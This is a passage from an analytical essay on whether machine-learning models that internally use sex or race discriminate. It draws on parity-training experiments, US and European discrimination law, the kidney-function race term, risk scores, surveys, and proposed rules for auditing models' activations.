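The second network has two outputs, called heads, which both read the same last layer. One head, f, scores the target. The other, g, estimates the protected attribute and gives a number close to 0 for one group and close to 1 for the other. The researchers then combined them:

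F(x) = f(x) + a₁·g(x) + a₂

The answer is yes if F(x) is above zero. The number a₁ is the bonus or deduction for belonging to group 1, and a₂ raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount.

The company with 200 applicants could use this formula to reach parity. Let f be an applicant's percentage chance of success minus 50, and let g be 1 for women and 0 for men. Setting a₁ to 30 and a₂ to −15 selects the same applicants for interview as the two cutoffs. A woman with a 40 per cent chance scores −10 + 30 − 15 = 5 and gets an interview. A man with a 60 per cent chance scores 10 + 0 − 15 = −5 and does not.

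The two heads can merge into one because each just multiplies the last layer's activations, z, by a set of weights, w, and adds a constant, b:

F(x) = (w_f + a₁·w_g)·z + (b_f + a₁·b_g + a₂)

If the last layer had two activations, f might have the weights (20, 5) and g the weights (0, 0.5). When a₁ is 30, the merged weights are (20, 20). The bonus for women is still there, but nobody could identify it from those two numbers, and the merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one.

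Lohaus and colleagues chose a₁ and a₂ to match the decisions of a network trained with the penalty. On attractiveness and sex, the resulting decisions agreed with that network's about as often as two penalised networks trained from different random starting weights agreed with each other. They also recovered the decisions of a network trained without any penalty, about as closely as retraining would, by subtracting a multiple of g from the penalised network's score.

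The researchers then tested whose decisions would change if the network took them for a member of the other group, by replacing each person's g(x) with the other group's median value. Among the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30 per cent of decisions, whereas retraining from a different random start changed about 7 per cent. With massaging and a smaller network, the swap changed up to 35 per cent. It changed far fewer decisions where training had narrowed the gap only slightly, as it did for smiling, and in those cases they could not easily separate the effect of sex from chance.

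The people affected are those whose f scores fall between the two groups' cutoffs. At the company, they are the 30 men and 30 women with a 40 or 60 per cent chance. In the real networks, Lohaus and colleagues could identify people who had probably lost out because of their apparent sex. They could not be certain about any one of them, because retraining alone would have changed some of the same decisions.

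The swap was also made in the two-headed network rather than the penalised network it imitates, and two programs can make the same decisions by different steps. Still, the close match and the probe results together are good evidence that the penalised networks used sex. Editing the penalised networks' activations, as Karvonen and Marks did with language models, would have been a more direct test.

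### Methods and models the finding may not cover

The experiments pursued demographic parity in two ways, by adding a penalty during training and by changing the training labels. Lohaus and colleagues did not test *fair representation learning*, which tries to remove the protected attribute from the activations, and they do not expect their result to hold for it. If the last layer contains no information about sex, any decision based on it satisfies parity. They note that these methods usually reduce accuracy more, and that earlier layers might still represent the attribute. They also did not test networks trained for other goals, such as equal error rates.

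Evidence from language models is mixed. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) concludes that how easily a probe can read an author's protected attributes is largely unrelated to how fairly a model performs across groups. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) finds that models from which sex was harder to extract also did better on many measures of bias, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the photographs. But it cites earlier work by Mendelson and Belinkov, who found that correcting a model's behaviour for another type of bias made that bias easier to extract. None of these results directly contradicts Lohaus and colleagues, since a model can perform equally well for two groups without selecting them at equal rates.

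The closest parallel is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, which found nearly equal mortgage approvals from a model that still represented applicants' race. It interprets this as suppression, meaning that the model keeps the racial signal in its middle layers and cancels its effect near the end. If so, the model reaches equal results differently from the photograph networks, which use the attribute to make the decision. The study does not establish whether training the model to follow instructions caused the suppression or the model already worked that way.

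### What *Ricci* forbids

For an American employer, the legal risk in correcting a model comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case about New Haven's firefighter exam. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) recounts that many candidates had studied for months for the exam, which would determine promotions for two years. The firm that designed it had interviewed extra minority firefighters and put two minority assessors on every three-person oral panel. Even so, all ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were White, as were seven of the nine eligible for captain. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Supreme Court held that, however good the city's aim, "the City made its employment decision because of race".

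The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A company that trains a network towards parity also acts before anyone has applied. But if the network works like the ones in the photograph experiments, it then adjusts for each applicant's race or sex.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim, a critic of the June 2026 opinion against impact liability, reads *Ricci* narrowly, as protecting people who had relied on a test the city had already announced. On her reading, future applicants have no right to be judged by any particular model, so an employer can replace a biased one. Suppose supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. Removing those ratings from the training data would take account of race, but White applicants would lose only an advantage they should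 never have had. Kim compares this with a case in which an employer advertised a post nationally to attract a more diverse field, and a male candidate lost to a woman. The court held that having to compete against more people was not a legal harm.

Bent accepts this argument for employers that discard a biased model but not for employers that add a racial constraint to one. A person chose the constraint and programmed the computer to follow it, which Bent thinks is enough to show intent. He would therefore treat any race-aware fairness constraint as disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it.

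Bent's preferred justification is voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a training scheme that reserved half its places for Black workers at a plant where they held 1.83 per cent of skilled craft jobs but made up 39 per cent of the local labour force. Under *Weber* and a later sex discrimination case, an employer must point to a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job. Its plan must not needlessly harm other workers, and any fixed quota must be temporary. Bent would also let employers act when their own tests predict that a model will produce a large disparity. He argues that the 1991 ban on different cutoffs does not cover algorithms, though Lohaus and colleagues think their two-headed network plainly violates it.

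Kim and Bent start from different positions but hold similar views on demographic parity. Kim thinks strategies that aim at proportional results are probably unlawful, because courts would see them as quotas. Bent thinks parity constraints are the type most open to constitutional challenge when a public body uses them. Both wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023, and Kim relies on earlier decisions that had let universities consider race. Public bodies are therefore in a weaker legal position now than either article suggests. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that American law would have to change before employers could safely use the tested methods, but that European law allows more room for correcting indirect discrimination.

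### Which model to compare

Bent and Kim disagree more sharply about how a rejected applicant could prove causation. Bent would have an engineer rerun the program without the fairness constraint. A rejected man who is hired in the second run would have an unusually strong case.

Kim replies that there is no single correct model to compare with the corrected one. Designers choose the data, the features and the definition of a good employee, and even removing one person from the training data can change another person's result. She also thinks the *Bostock* test, which changes one thing at a time, is wrong for algorithms, and that looking "inside the machine" is a mistake. She asks instead whether the applicant would have succeeded if the designers had not decided to take race into account.

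Lohaus and colleagues share Kim's doubt about a single rerun, but their experiment suggests a way around it. The swap changed far more decisions than retraining alone did, so it had a systematic effect. A claimant's expert could apply the same reasoning to one person by retraining the employer's model many times with and without the constraint. If a man got an interview in 95 of 100 runs without the constraint and in 5 of 100 with it, chance would be a poor explanation for his rejection. Kim could still object that the employer might have built an entirely different model. But the model it would have used without the constraint is a reasonable baseline, and courts often have to judge what an employer would probably have done.

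### Use in design and use in decisions

Kim doubts that the law should depend on whether a model receives race during training or when it makes a decision. A malicious designer could use race only in training, to find stand-ins for race that exclude Black applicants. And a model that receives race when it makes a decision might use it to weigh other facts correctly. Unstable housing, for example, might be a weaker sign of future offending for Black defendants than for White ones, and a model without access to race would have to give it the same weight for everyone.

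The photograph experiments give another reason for doubt, since those networks received sex only in training and inferred it afterwards. A more informative test is whether the finished model's answer depends on its estimate of the applicant's group.

| Practice | Where people or the model use sex | Does the answer depend on the applicant's apparent sex? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing interview rates for men and women | Testing | No |
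| Removing a rating that unfairly marks women down | Design | Not because of the correction |
| Training with a parity penalty | Training, and often again inside the model | Often |
| Setting separate cutoffs | Every decision | Yes, for anyone between the cutoffs |

An employer cannot tell from its training method alone whether a parity penalty has produced something like separate cutoffs, so it has to test the finished network.

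### Who can accept a parity-trained network

Someone who thinks it wrong to treat any individual differently because of sex has to reject a network that works like the two-headed one, openly or not. They can still support better data, fairer ratings and wider recruitment. But if a gap remains, they have to accept it or use a method that removes information about sex from the activations and probably makes worse predictions. At the company with 200 applicants, they would leave the interviews at 70 men and 30 women.

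People who object to the use of protected attributes because it demeans or subordinates can allow more exceptions. Hellman and Moreau could probably accept a bonus that brings more women into a job that has long excluded them, since it hardly suggests that men are worth less. They would find it harder to defend the network that rejected experienced women for having short hair, because it penalised them for not looking enough like women.

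People who judge by effects can accept the network more easily than others can, but they have little reason to prefer it to open, separate cutoffs for each group. When both methods select the same number of people from each group, the cutoffs are at least as accurate and keep each group's members in order of merit. For people who judge by effects, the main drawbacks of parity are that the company's 100 interviews include about four fewer good workers and that 20 men lose their places. Whether parity justifies these losses depends on how an interview affects the women who gain one, which the selection rates do not measure.

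Someone who asks for a justification needs to know why the scores differed. In the university experiment, a correction in women's favour would partly undo the simulated discrimination, and a man who lost his place might have had it only because of that discrimination. Lohaus and colleagues suggest a similar legal defence. If the records behind f are biased against women, a man and a woman with equal f scores are not really in the same position, and treating them differently is easier to defend. An employer that relied on this defence would need independent evidence of the bias and an explanation of why it adjusted for sex instead of correcting the records. The defence would fail if the scores were accurate, as they were at the company.

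## Whether accurate or helpful use wrongs anyone

Anyone who calls a model's internal use of protected attributes wrong whatever the outcome has to condemn it even when the results are good. But a decision that looks harmless by one measure can be harmful by another, so the first task is to decide which results count.

### Equal approvals, unequal losses

The masking bank looks fair only by its approval rates, which show how it treats groups but not which individuals got a loan or what happened to them afterwards. A bank that ignores race and approves every keen applicant also approves 50 White and 50 Black applicants. White applicants get the same answers at both banks, but every Black applicant gets the opposite answer, so masking denies 50 Black people a loan they wanted. Approval rates don't reflect this loss because they count an unwanted offer the same as a wanted one. Averages can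 also hide losses within a group. When Lipton and colleagues trained models to hire men and women at equal rates, women with short hair lost out.

The version in which the bank sorts by house number comes closer to using race without a bad outcome, and a version with a coin comes closer still. Suppose the bank tosses a coin for each applicant, approving White applicants on heads and Black applicants on tails. Everyone has an even chance of a loan, but each person the bank turns away would have got one on the same toss if they had been of the other race, which is enough to satisfy the test in *Bostock*.

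It is hard to say what these applicants have lost, because race made no difference to their chances. In *Bostock*, the imaginary employer who fired Hannah and Bob also treated the sexes alike, but he punished each of them for failing to fit a stereotype. A coin toss does not require anyone to fit a stereotype. A person who wrote this rule would have to explain why they brought race into it, and might have no decent answer. If a training procedure produced the rule by accident, the rule seems to wrong nobody.

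An applicant's house number, unlike a coin toss, stays the same from bank to bank. If ten banks each tossed their own coin, about one applicant in a thousand would be rejected by all ten, but if they shared the house-number model, half would be. A rule that approved odd-numbered houses in every postcode would shut out just as many people, so this harm comes from sharing an arbitrary rule, not from using race.

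### The race term in kidney equations

Doctors judge how advanced kidney disease is by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. This is hard to measure, so laboratories estimate it, usually from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A high level suggests disease, but muscles produce creatinine, so a muscular person can have a high level despite healthy kidneys.

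Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that the first widely used equation for estimating kidney function, published in 1999, included race on the ground that Black people have more muscle on average. It raised every Black patient's estimate by 21 per cent, and a later equation did so by 16 per cent.

In the United States, patients can usually join the transplant waiting list once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Suppose two patients, one White and one Black, would both have an estimate of 18 based on their blood tests, ages and sexes. The White patient qualifies. The equation multiplies the Black patient's estimate by 1.16, which raises it to 20.9, so he has to wait until his kidneys deteriorate further and his unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.2. The equation's designers were trying to estimate kidney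 function, not to decide who should get a kidney. The harm came from a separate waiting-list rule, under which a higher estimate meant a delay.

The accuracy of the race term is disputed. Obayemi and colleagues call the claim about muscle a misconception without evidence, while some participants in the debate thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to activists. Even if the claim was true on average, the equation treated a slight Black woman as more muscular than she was. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of reasoning about pensions in *Manhart*. Doctors could also rely less on race by measuring more. An equation that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, needed an adjustment of only 8 per cent, which suggests that race was a proxy for something a blood test could partly detect.

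In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation that does not use race. The national transplant network required it from July 2022, and from January 2023 it made transplant centres look for Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and give them credit for the lost time. At Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 candidates received credit, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7 years. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. Another 104 candidates received no credit because the centre could not find old laboratory results that would prove the delay.

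Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 candidates nationally. According to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, centres had given credit to 21,119 people by June 2025. Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants* reports that transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among others. Other candidates may still have received fewer transplants because of the policy. Black candidates made up 31 per cent of the sample, so if the supply of kidneys stayed the same, their gain would mean about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else, which could be too small a drop to detect. Both studies also concern people who were already waiting, so they provide little evidence about how new patients fare under the new equation.

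KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties moving away from race-based tools. The kidney equation is a good reason to check such tools, but it is a poor test of whether using race is wrong whatever its effects, because someone who objects to all use of race and someone who looked only at the years of waiting would both have removed the race term. They would disagree if the term had been accurate, lowered Black patients' estimates, and got them onto the transplant list sooner. Whether a lower estimate helps a patient can also depend on the decision. Doctors use the same estimates to set doses of some drugs, so an estimate that is too low may deprive a patient of an effective dose.

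### Sex in predictions of reoffending

In criminal justice, accurate predictions can favour a disadvantaged group. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers) cites research showing that tools that ignore sex overestimate women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men have the same record, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men would reoffend if released before trial. A score that ignores sex puts everyone's risk at 30 per cent, while one that includes it puts the women's at 20 per cent and the men's at 40 per cent. If judges detain anyone above 25 per cent, all 100 women go to jail under the first score but would go free under the second. If the cut-off is 35 per cent, judges release everyone when they use the first score, but jail all 100 men when they use the second.

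A woman in the first case can complain that she is in jail because of how men behave, and a man in the second that he is in jail because of how other men behave. Every score judges people by what others have done, so neither complaint is decisive alone. But including sex at the lower cut-off frees 100 women whose risk is below the limit that judges have set for everybody, and it is difficult to tell them that treating them fairly requires jailing them.

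Eric Loomis was in the man's position when a Wisconsin judge sentenced him with the help of COMPAS. The state's supreme court accepted accuracy as a reason for considering sex. But as Nyarko and colleagues explain, it did not decide whether doing so violates the Equal Protection Clause, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Accuracy is also a weaker defence in sentencing than in detention before trial, which is meant to prevent harm. A sentence also punishes someone for what they did, and Loomis's sex was not part of what he did.

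Anyone who accepts the use of sex in these risk scores has to explain why an employer may not charge women more for pensions that cost more. One answer is that jail is so serious that judges should use the best available estimate, but that would permit longer detention for men as well as shorter detention for women. Another is that the higher pension charge hurt women while the risk score helps them, but then whether sex may be used depends on which group benefits.

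Using race could also correct a misleading record. Nyarko and colleagues describe the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's argument that if police arrest Black men for minor offences and let White men go, three earlier arrests are a weaker sign of danger in a Black defendant than in a White one. A score that ignores race would then overstate the Black defendant's risk. But the same policing makes him more likely to be arrested again for trivial conduct, and a model trained to predict arrests would count that as reoffending. Adding race might therefore raise his score instead of lowering it.

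### Should the rule be symmetrical?

People outside historically disadvantaged groups can lose out too. In recent tests of résumé screening, language models mostly favoured women and Black candidates. If Ana's company used a model that took three points off men's scores, a man called Carl could lose an interview just as she did.

The argument for treating the two alike is that Carl lost the same chance as Ana, because of a trait he can control no more than she can control hers. He may have benefited little from the history of men as a group. Lippert-Rasmussen gives extra weight to harms suffered by the badly off, so he would have reason to side with Carl if Carl was poor and the woman who got his place was rich.

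By contrast, a deduction for being a woman adds to obstacles that women meet elsewhere, and people can more reasonably read it as a judgment that women matter less. Hellman and Moreau can therefore treat Ana's complaint as more serious. Even so, not every bonus for women is acceptable. If nobody chose the bonus to correct an injustice, it may be just as large in occupations where women already hold most of the jobs, and its size will depend on chance features of the model's training.

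The credit for kidney patients is easier to defend. It depends on race, since only Black candidates can receive it. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) presents it as a remedy for candidates whom the old equations disadvantaged. Each candidate needs a laboratory record showing that the race term kept their estimate above 20. A centre could find the same people by looking for anyone whose estimate a laboratory had raised because of race, so even someone who wants a symmetrical rule can accept the credit. Giving every Black candidate two extra years would be different, because it would use race as a stand-in for disadvantage and reward people whom the equation had never delayed.

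The better rule is to require everyone who uses a protected attribute to justify it, and to accept history as a justification when it explains the particular loss the use is meant to repair. This rule would allow the kidney credit but not an accidental bonus for women. Responsibility for the original delay is still in dispute. UNOS wants a court to drop it from a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

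Public opinion divides on the same question. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 1,193 US residents for *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), about half of them on hiring and half on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured privileged ones, or treated similar people equally, while a control group wasn't told whom it favoured. Equal treatment got the best ratings in both settings. For hiring, participants rated favouring marginalised groups above favouring privileged ones, but for bail they rated the two about equally badly.

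The more liberal participants were, the more they supported hiring algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. On bail, opinion divided more clearly by race, and White participants were less favourable than others. Telling people that the system had a history of injustice made no detectable difference. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree partly about who is marginalised. Liberals did name more such groups, but that correlation can't show which belief came first.

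### What people accept once they know the effects

Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people's opposition to using race or sex depends on the effects they expect. In July 2020 they asked 1,009 US adults to choose between two tools for deciding whom to release before trial, one that ignored a defendant's race and one that considered it. Half the participants answered the same question about sex. With no further information, 90 per cent preferred to leave out race and 65 per cent preferred to leave out sex.

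Some participants first read a short passage giving either Mayson's argument about arrests or a similar argument that ignoring sex overstates women's risk. They averaged close to zero on a scale from −3 (a strong preference for ignoring the trait) to 3 (a strong preference for using it). The passage had similar effects on separate samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

The researchers conclude that many people value ignoring race mainly as a way to protect disadvantaged groups, but their results also fit another explanation. A separate group of participants saw only release figures, such as a tool that used race and released 70 per cent of Black defendants and 30 per cent of White ones. Their support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released, but it never reached the level found among people who read the passage. Many of the passage's readers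 who preferred to use race said that the predictions would be better, and only two clearly mentioned releasing more Black defendants. These readers may have concluded that ignoring race judges Black defendants unfairly, which is a concern about how the tool treats people as well as about its effects. The passage was also one-sided.

People are much more willing to let doctors use race. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, surveyed 1,750 US adults, and about 80 per cent wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. Among Black and Hispanic respondents, 29 and 30 per cent wanted race left out, compared with 17 per cent of White respondents. If the doctor used race without asking, 31 per cent were uncomfortable, but only 8 per cent were if the doctor discussed how and why it was relevant.

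In January 2026, well after the American change, *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* surveyed 994 volunteers in 43 countries about calculators for kidney function, lung function and heart disease. Between 40 and 48 per cent preferred versions that included race, and 17 to 28 per cent preferred versions without it. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but their answers do not fit a general belief that using race is always wrong.

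### Accuracy, prejudice and blame

Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026), in *Discrimination Preferences*, tested with real money whether people object to accurate generalisations. They asked 3,537 UK adults to choose which six workers, usually from a pool of 12, should receive a bonus. Each pool contained two groups, such as men and women, and participants knew each group's productivity but not each worker's. An average of 93 per cent of participants refused to favour either group when the two were equally productive, but only 47 per cent refused when one was more productive, even though favouring it earned them nothing.

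Many participants evidently thought that the more productive group deserved more. But rewarding a group for its average also rewards its least productive members for work that others did, so the preference is less fair to individuals than it may seem. By contrast, *When is Discrimination Unfair?* (Kuhn and Osaki, 2022) found that Americans judged imaginary employers who discriminated by race the same way whether the employers acted on personal taste or on statistics, though participants did care how good the statistical information was. The studies differ in country, method and definition of taste, so people's tolerance of accurate discrimination may depend heavily on how researchers describe it.

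People also tend to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. In one of the eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues (2022) told participants that a software company hired almost no women because women got lower ratings in the first stage of screening. Outrage at the ratings averaged 73 out of 100 when a human specialist had given them and 61 when an algorithm had. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference. A British sample of about 1,500 people showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

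That gap disappeared when the researchers asked about the company. Outrage toward the company averaged 65 when its algorithm discriminated and 60 when its employee did, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who read about the algorithm were already angrier at the company before they heard of any discrimination. The similar levels of outrage fit the argument that a model owes nobody equal consideration but the company using it does. However, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

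Surveys can't show that a practice is right, since majorities have approved of serious discrimination. Diao and colleagues say that patients' preferences alone cannot justify including or excluding race. But philosophers often argue from what seems wrong in an example, and experiments can test how widely people share that reaction and whether new information changes it. Surveys are more directly relevant to Hellman's theory, because what an act expresses depends partly on how people interpret it, although she asks how they could reasonably interpret it. Surveys also matter for consent in medicine, where a patient can decide whether to accept a doctor's use of race.

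### Cases that each rule handles badly

An absolute ban on internal use would forbid the coin rule, which leaves everyone's chances equal. It would also require judges to rely on a risk score that they know is too high for women. A defender of the ban could ask for better information about each defendant, which might solve the problem but may not exist when a judge has to decide. A defender could also ask for a higher cut-off, but that would also release a larger number of dangerous men. The ban also needs an exception for remedies like the kidney credit, unless its defenders describe the remedy without mentioning race.

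Judging by effects alone works badly in other cases. Suppose a bank's model refuses 50 keen Black applicants because of their race and gives their loans to 50 other Black applicants who are just as keen and creditworthy. The group has lost nothing, and the total benefit is the same. A theory that counts individual losses can include those of the first 50, but it treats them like the losses of people who came second in a fair competition, and the 50 could reasonably object that this competition was unfair.

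A longer sentence based on sex is an even harder case for this view. If men reoffend more often, adding a year to every man's sentence might prevent enough crime to outweigh the harm to the men in prison. Someone who judges only by effects would then have to approve, and the only reason they could give a man who was never going to reoffend is that his extra year made other people safer.

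## Standards an internal audit could enforce

An examiner checking the model that scored Ana would need a standard for what to look for inside it and how much use of a protected attribute is too much. The main laws on automated decisions require companies to count outcomes, describe inputs or check training data, but none sets such a standard or requires an examiner to look at a model's activations.

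### What current rules examine

| Rule | Start date | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Outcomes: selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| US health department, rule on patient-care decision tools | May 2025 | Inputs: whether a tool takes account of race, sex, age or disability |
| California, employment rules | October 2025 | No required test, but evidence of bias testing counts in a lawsuit |
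| New Jersey, disparate-impact rules | December 2025 | Outcomes |
| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Inputs, and how a tool processed one person's data |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | January 2027 | Inputs and principal factors |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | 2027 or 2028 | Training and test data |

In New York, an independent auditor compares how often a hiring tool selects people from each group, and the employer publishes the figures, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer that used the masking bank's rule could report equal selection rates every year. The health rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that take race and similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That search would not have flagged race in the program that predicted patients' costs, because race was not an input.

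California's privacy rules come closest to addressing how a model works. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, they cover tools whose output a business uses without human involvement. An applicant can ask how the tool processed their information, including the tool's parameters. Ana could learn something about her own score, but she could not compare it with a man's. The business must also offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person, unless the tool only assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. This exception gives businesses a reason to test their tools.

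Colorado's first AI law would have gone further by imposing a duty of reasonable care and requiring annual impact assessments, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about, for example, a job, a home or a loan. Anyone the company turns down can ask which categories of personal data the tool used, and can request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the developer need not disclose the model's weights. The law requires no bias test and leaves discrimination to existing law. A company cannot defend itself against a discrimination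 claim by showing that it gave the required notices.

The state's attorney general, who alone enforces the notice duties, was still revising the detailed rules in October. The office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that this promise is not binding. A legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could also delay the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

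The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring tools, to examine their data sets for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases (*Article 10*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer can examine a data set without running a model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that these duties will not apply until 2027 or 2028. The amendment that delayed them, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also lets more companies process sensitive data to test for bias.

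A legislature that wanted examiners to look inside models could choose among four rules. The figures below are illustrative because no regulator has set any.

### If sex must not be readable

Under a *recovery rule*, a model fails if an examiner can read the protected attribute from its activations. The examiner trains several probes, including small neural networks, on the model's activations for CVs from men and women, then tests them on new CVs. The limit for a probe's score might be 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The developer must show that every probe scores below the limit, or edit or retrain the model until they all do.

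The best argument for this rule is also the argument for marking exams anonymously. Universities hide candidates' names without first proving that any marker is prejudiced, because a marker who doesn't know a candidate's sex cannot hold it against her. The same precaution makes sense for models whose behaviour changes with the prompt, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer. A model with no information about sex could not have started to favour women when the prompt changed.

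But almost every model would fail the rule. Glocker and colleagues could read race even from a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so a rule that fails it isn't measuring discrimination. A language model that represents sex only to choose the right pronoun would fail too. Swisher proposes checking only whether the final decisions reveal the attribute, which would avoid these failures but would pass the masking bank.

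This rule suits data protection law, which restricts the handling of sensitive information even when it harms no one, but not discrimination law. Even the majority in *Callais* accepted that legislators may know voters' race as long as they don't act on it.

### If sex must not change decisions

Under an *effect rule*, the examiner tests whether the model would have decided differently if the applicant were of the other sex. The examiner runs each application through the model, then runs it again after changing the model's representation of the applicant's sex to what it would be for an equivalent applicant of the other sex. If the application states the applicant's sex, the examiner changes that too. The examiner counts the decisions that change and subtracts the number that change after a random edit of the same size. A model fails if the result is more than 1 per cent of applications.

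The examiner has to prove the effect. The company can rebut the finding by showing that the edit also altered another trait and that this trait explains the result. If it can't, it must remove the effect, rescore past applicants and reconsider anyone whose result changes.

The examiner has to count changed decisions, because comparing averages would miss the masking bank. The sample also has to be large enough to detect rare changes. If none of 300 randomly chosen decisions changes, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of change is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 decisions, again with no changes.

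Any limit allows some use of a protected attribute. Suppose again that 1,000 women apply to Ana's company and the deduction costs 45 of them, or 4.5 per cent, an interview. The model then fails a limit of 1 per cent and passes one of 5 per cent. With fewer women near the cut-off, the same deduction would change fewer decisions. An examiner who measured scores instead would find a three-point deduction in either case, and would also detect it in Beth's score, where it did not change the result. It therefore makes sense to set separate limits for changed decisions and changed scores. Someone who thinks that any use wrongs people can accept these limits as allowances for measurement error, but not as permission to keep a small, known deduction.

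The strength of the effect rule is that it tests the complaint Ana would make, that a man with her CV would have got an interview. She does not have to prove what anyone intended or how women fared as a group.

The rule fits Title VII as the Supreme Court read it in *Bostock*, at least if a court does not also require the employer to know about the deduction. It also fits direct discrimination law in Europe and Britain. Weerts and colleagues find that courts there ask whether a criterion had a "significant influence" on the outcome, even if it was not the main cause. Judges have not set a percentage for how much influence is significant.

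Those courts also require a very close link between the criterion and the protected attribute, but they disagree about how close it must be. British judges have required that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the attribute. A model that misclassifies a few men as women and lowers their scores would not meet that test for direct discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has been more flexible, holding that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct religious discrimination even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Ana's case would therefore be stronger before a court that followed the European approach.

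### If the company may give its reasons

A *justification rule* uses the same experiment and limit, but a company whose model exceeds the limit can try to justify the model's use of the protected attribute. The company must produce a purpose that it recorded before it started using the model, then retrain the model several times without the attribute's influence. If one of the new versions predicts about as well, allowing for ordinary variation between training runs, the original fails. Otherwise, the examiner weighs what the use achieves against the harm to the people it disadvantages. A company that succeeds may keep only as much of the use as its purpose needs. One that fails must remove the use and reconsider the people affected.

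Asking for the purpose in advance would rule out most accidental uses. Nobody at Ana's company chose the three-point deduction, so nobody could have written down a reason for it. American courts take a similar approach to laws that classify by sex, rejecting reasons that officials invented after someone sued.

Only this rule can distinguish Ana's deduction from the credit that transplant centres gave Black kidney patients, because only this rule depends on the purpose of the use. An employer that trained a model towards parity could also pass if it had evidence that past managers had underrated women.

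The weakness is that the examiner has to make the moral judgment that Datta and colleagues left to their oracle, and two examiners might judge the same model differently. A regulator could reduce the disagreement by publishing lists of acceptable and unacceptable purposes. For hiring, the unacceptable purposes would include saving money, which the Supreme Court refused to accept in *Manhart*.

American courts apply something like this rule when a government classifies people by race or sex. European courts apply a milder version to indirect discrimination and to age. The rule fits Title VII less well, because the statute gives employers no general defence for treating someone worse on the basis of race or sex. The Supreme Court did, however, allow some voluntary affirmative action in *Weber*.

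### If outcomes come first

Under an *outcome rule*, the examiner opens the model only after finding a gap between groups. The threshold could be the four-fifths ratio, together with a statistical test to rule out chance. Whoever brings the complaint has to show the gap, and the company then has to prove that the model is necessary for the job. To find the cause, the examiner switches off the model's suspected use of the protected attribute and reruns the applications. If the gap shrinks and the predictions stay about as good, the company has to adopt the changed model.

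Such an alternative will often exist. Kim and Eisler cite research by Emily Black and colleagues on "model multiplicity", the finding that many different models can predict the same thing about equally well. Besides removing the model's use of sex, the examiner can try other training data or a different definition of success.

The hospital program that predicted patients' costs is the best argument for this rule. An examiner who looked only for internal use of protected attributes could have approved it, but the researchers who exposed it started by comparing patients' health.

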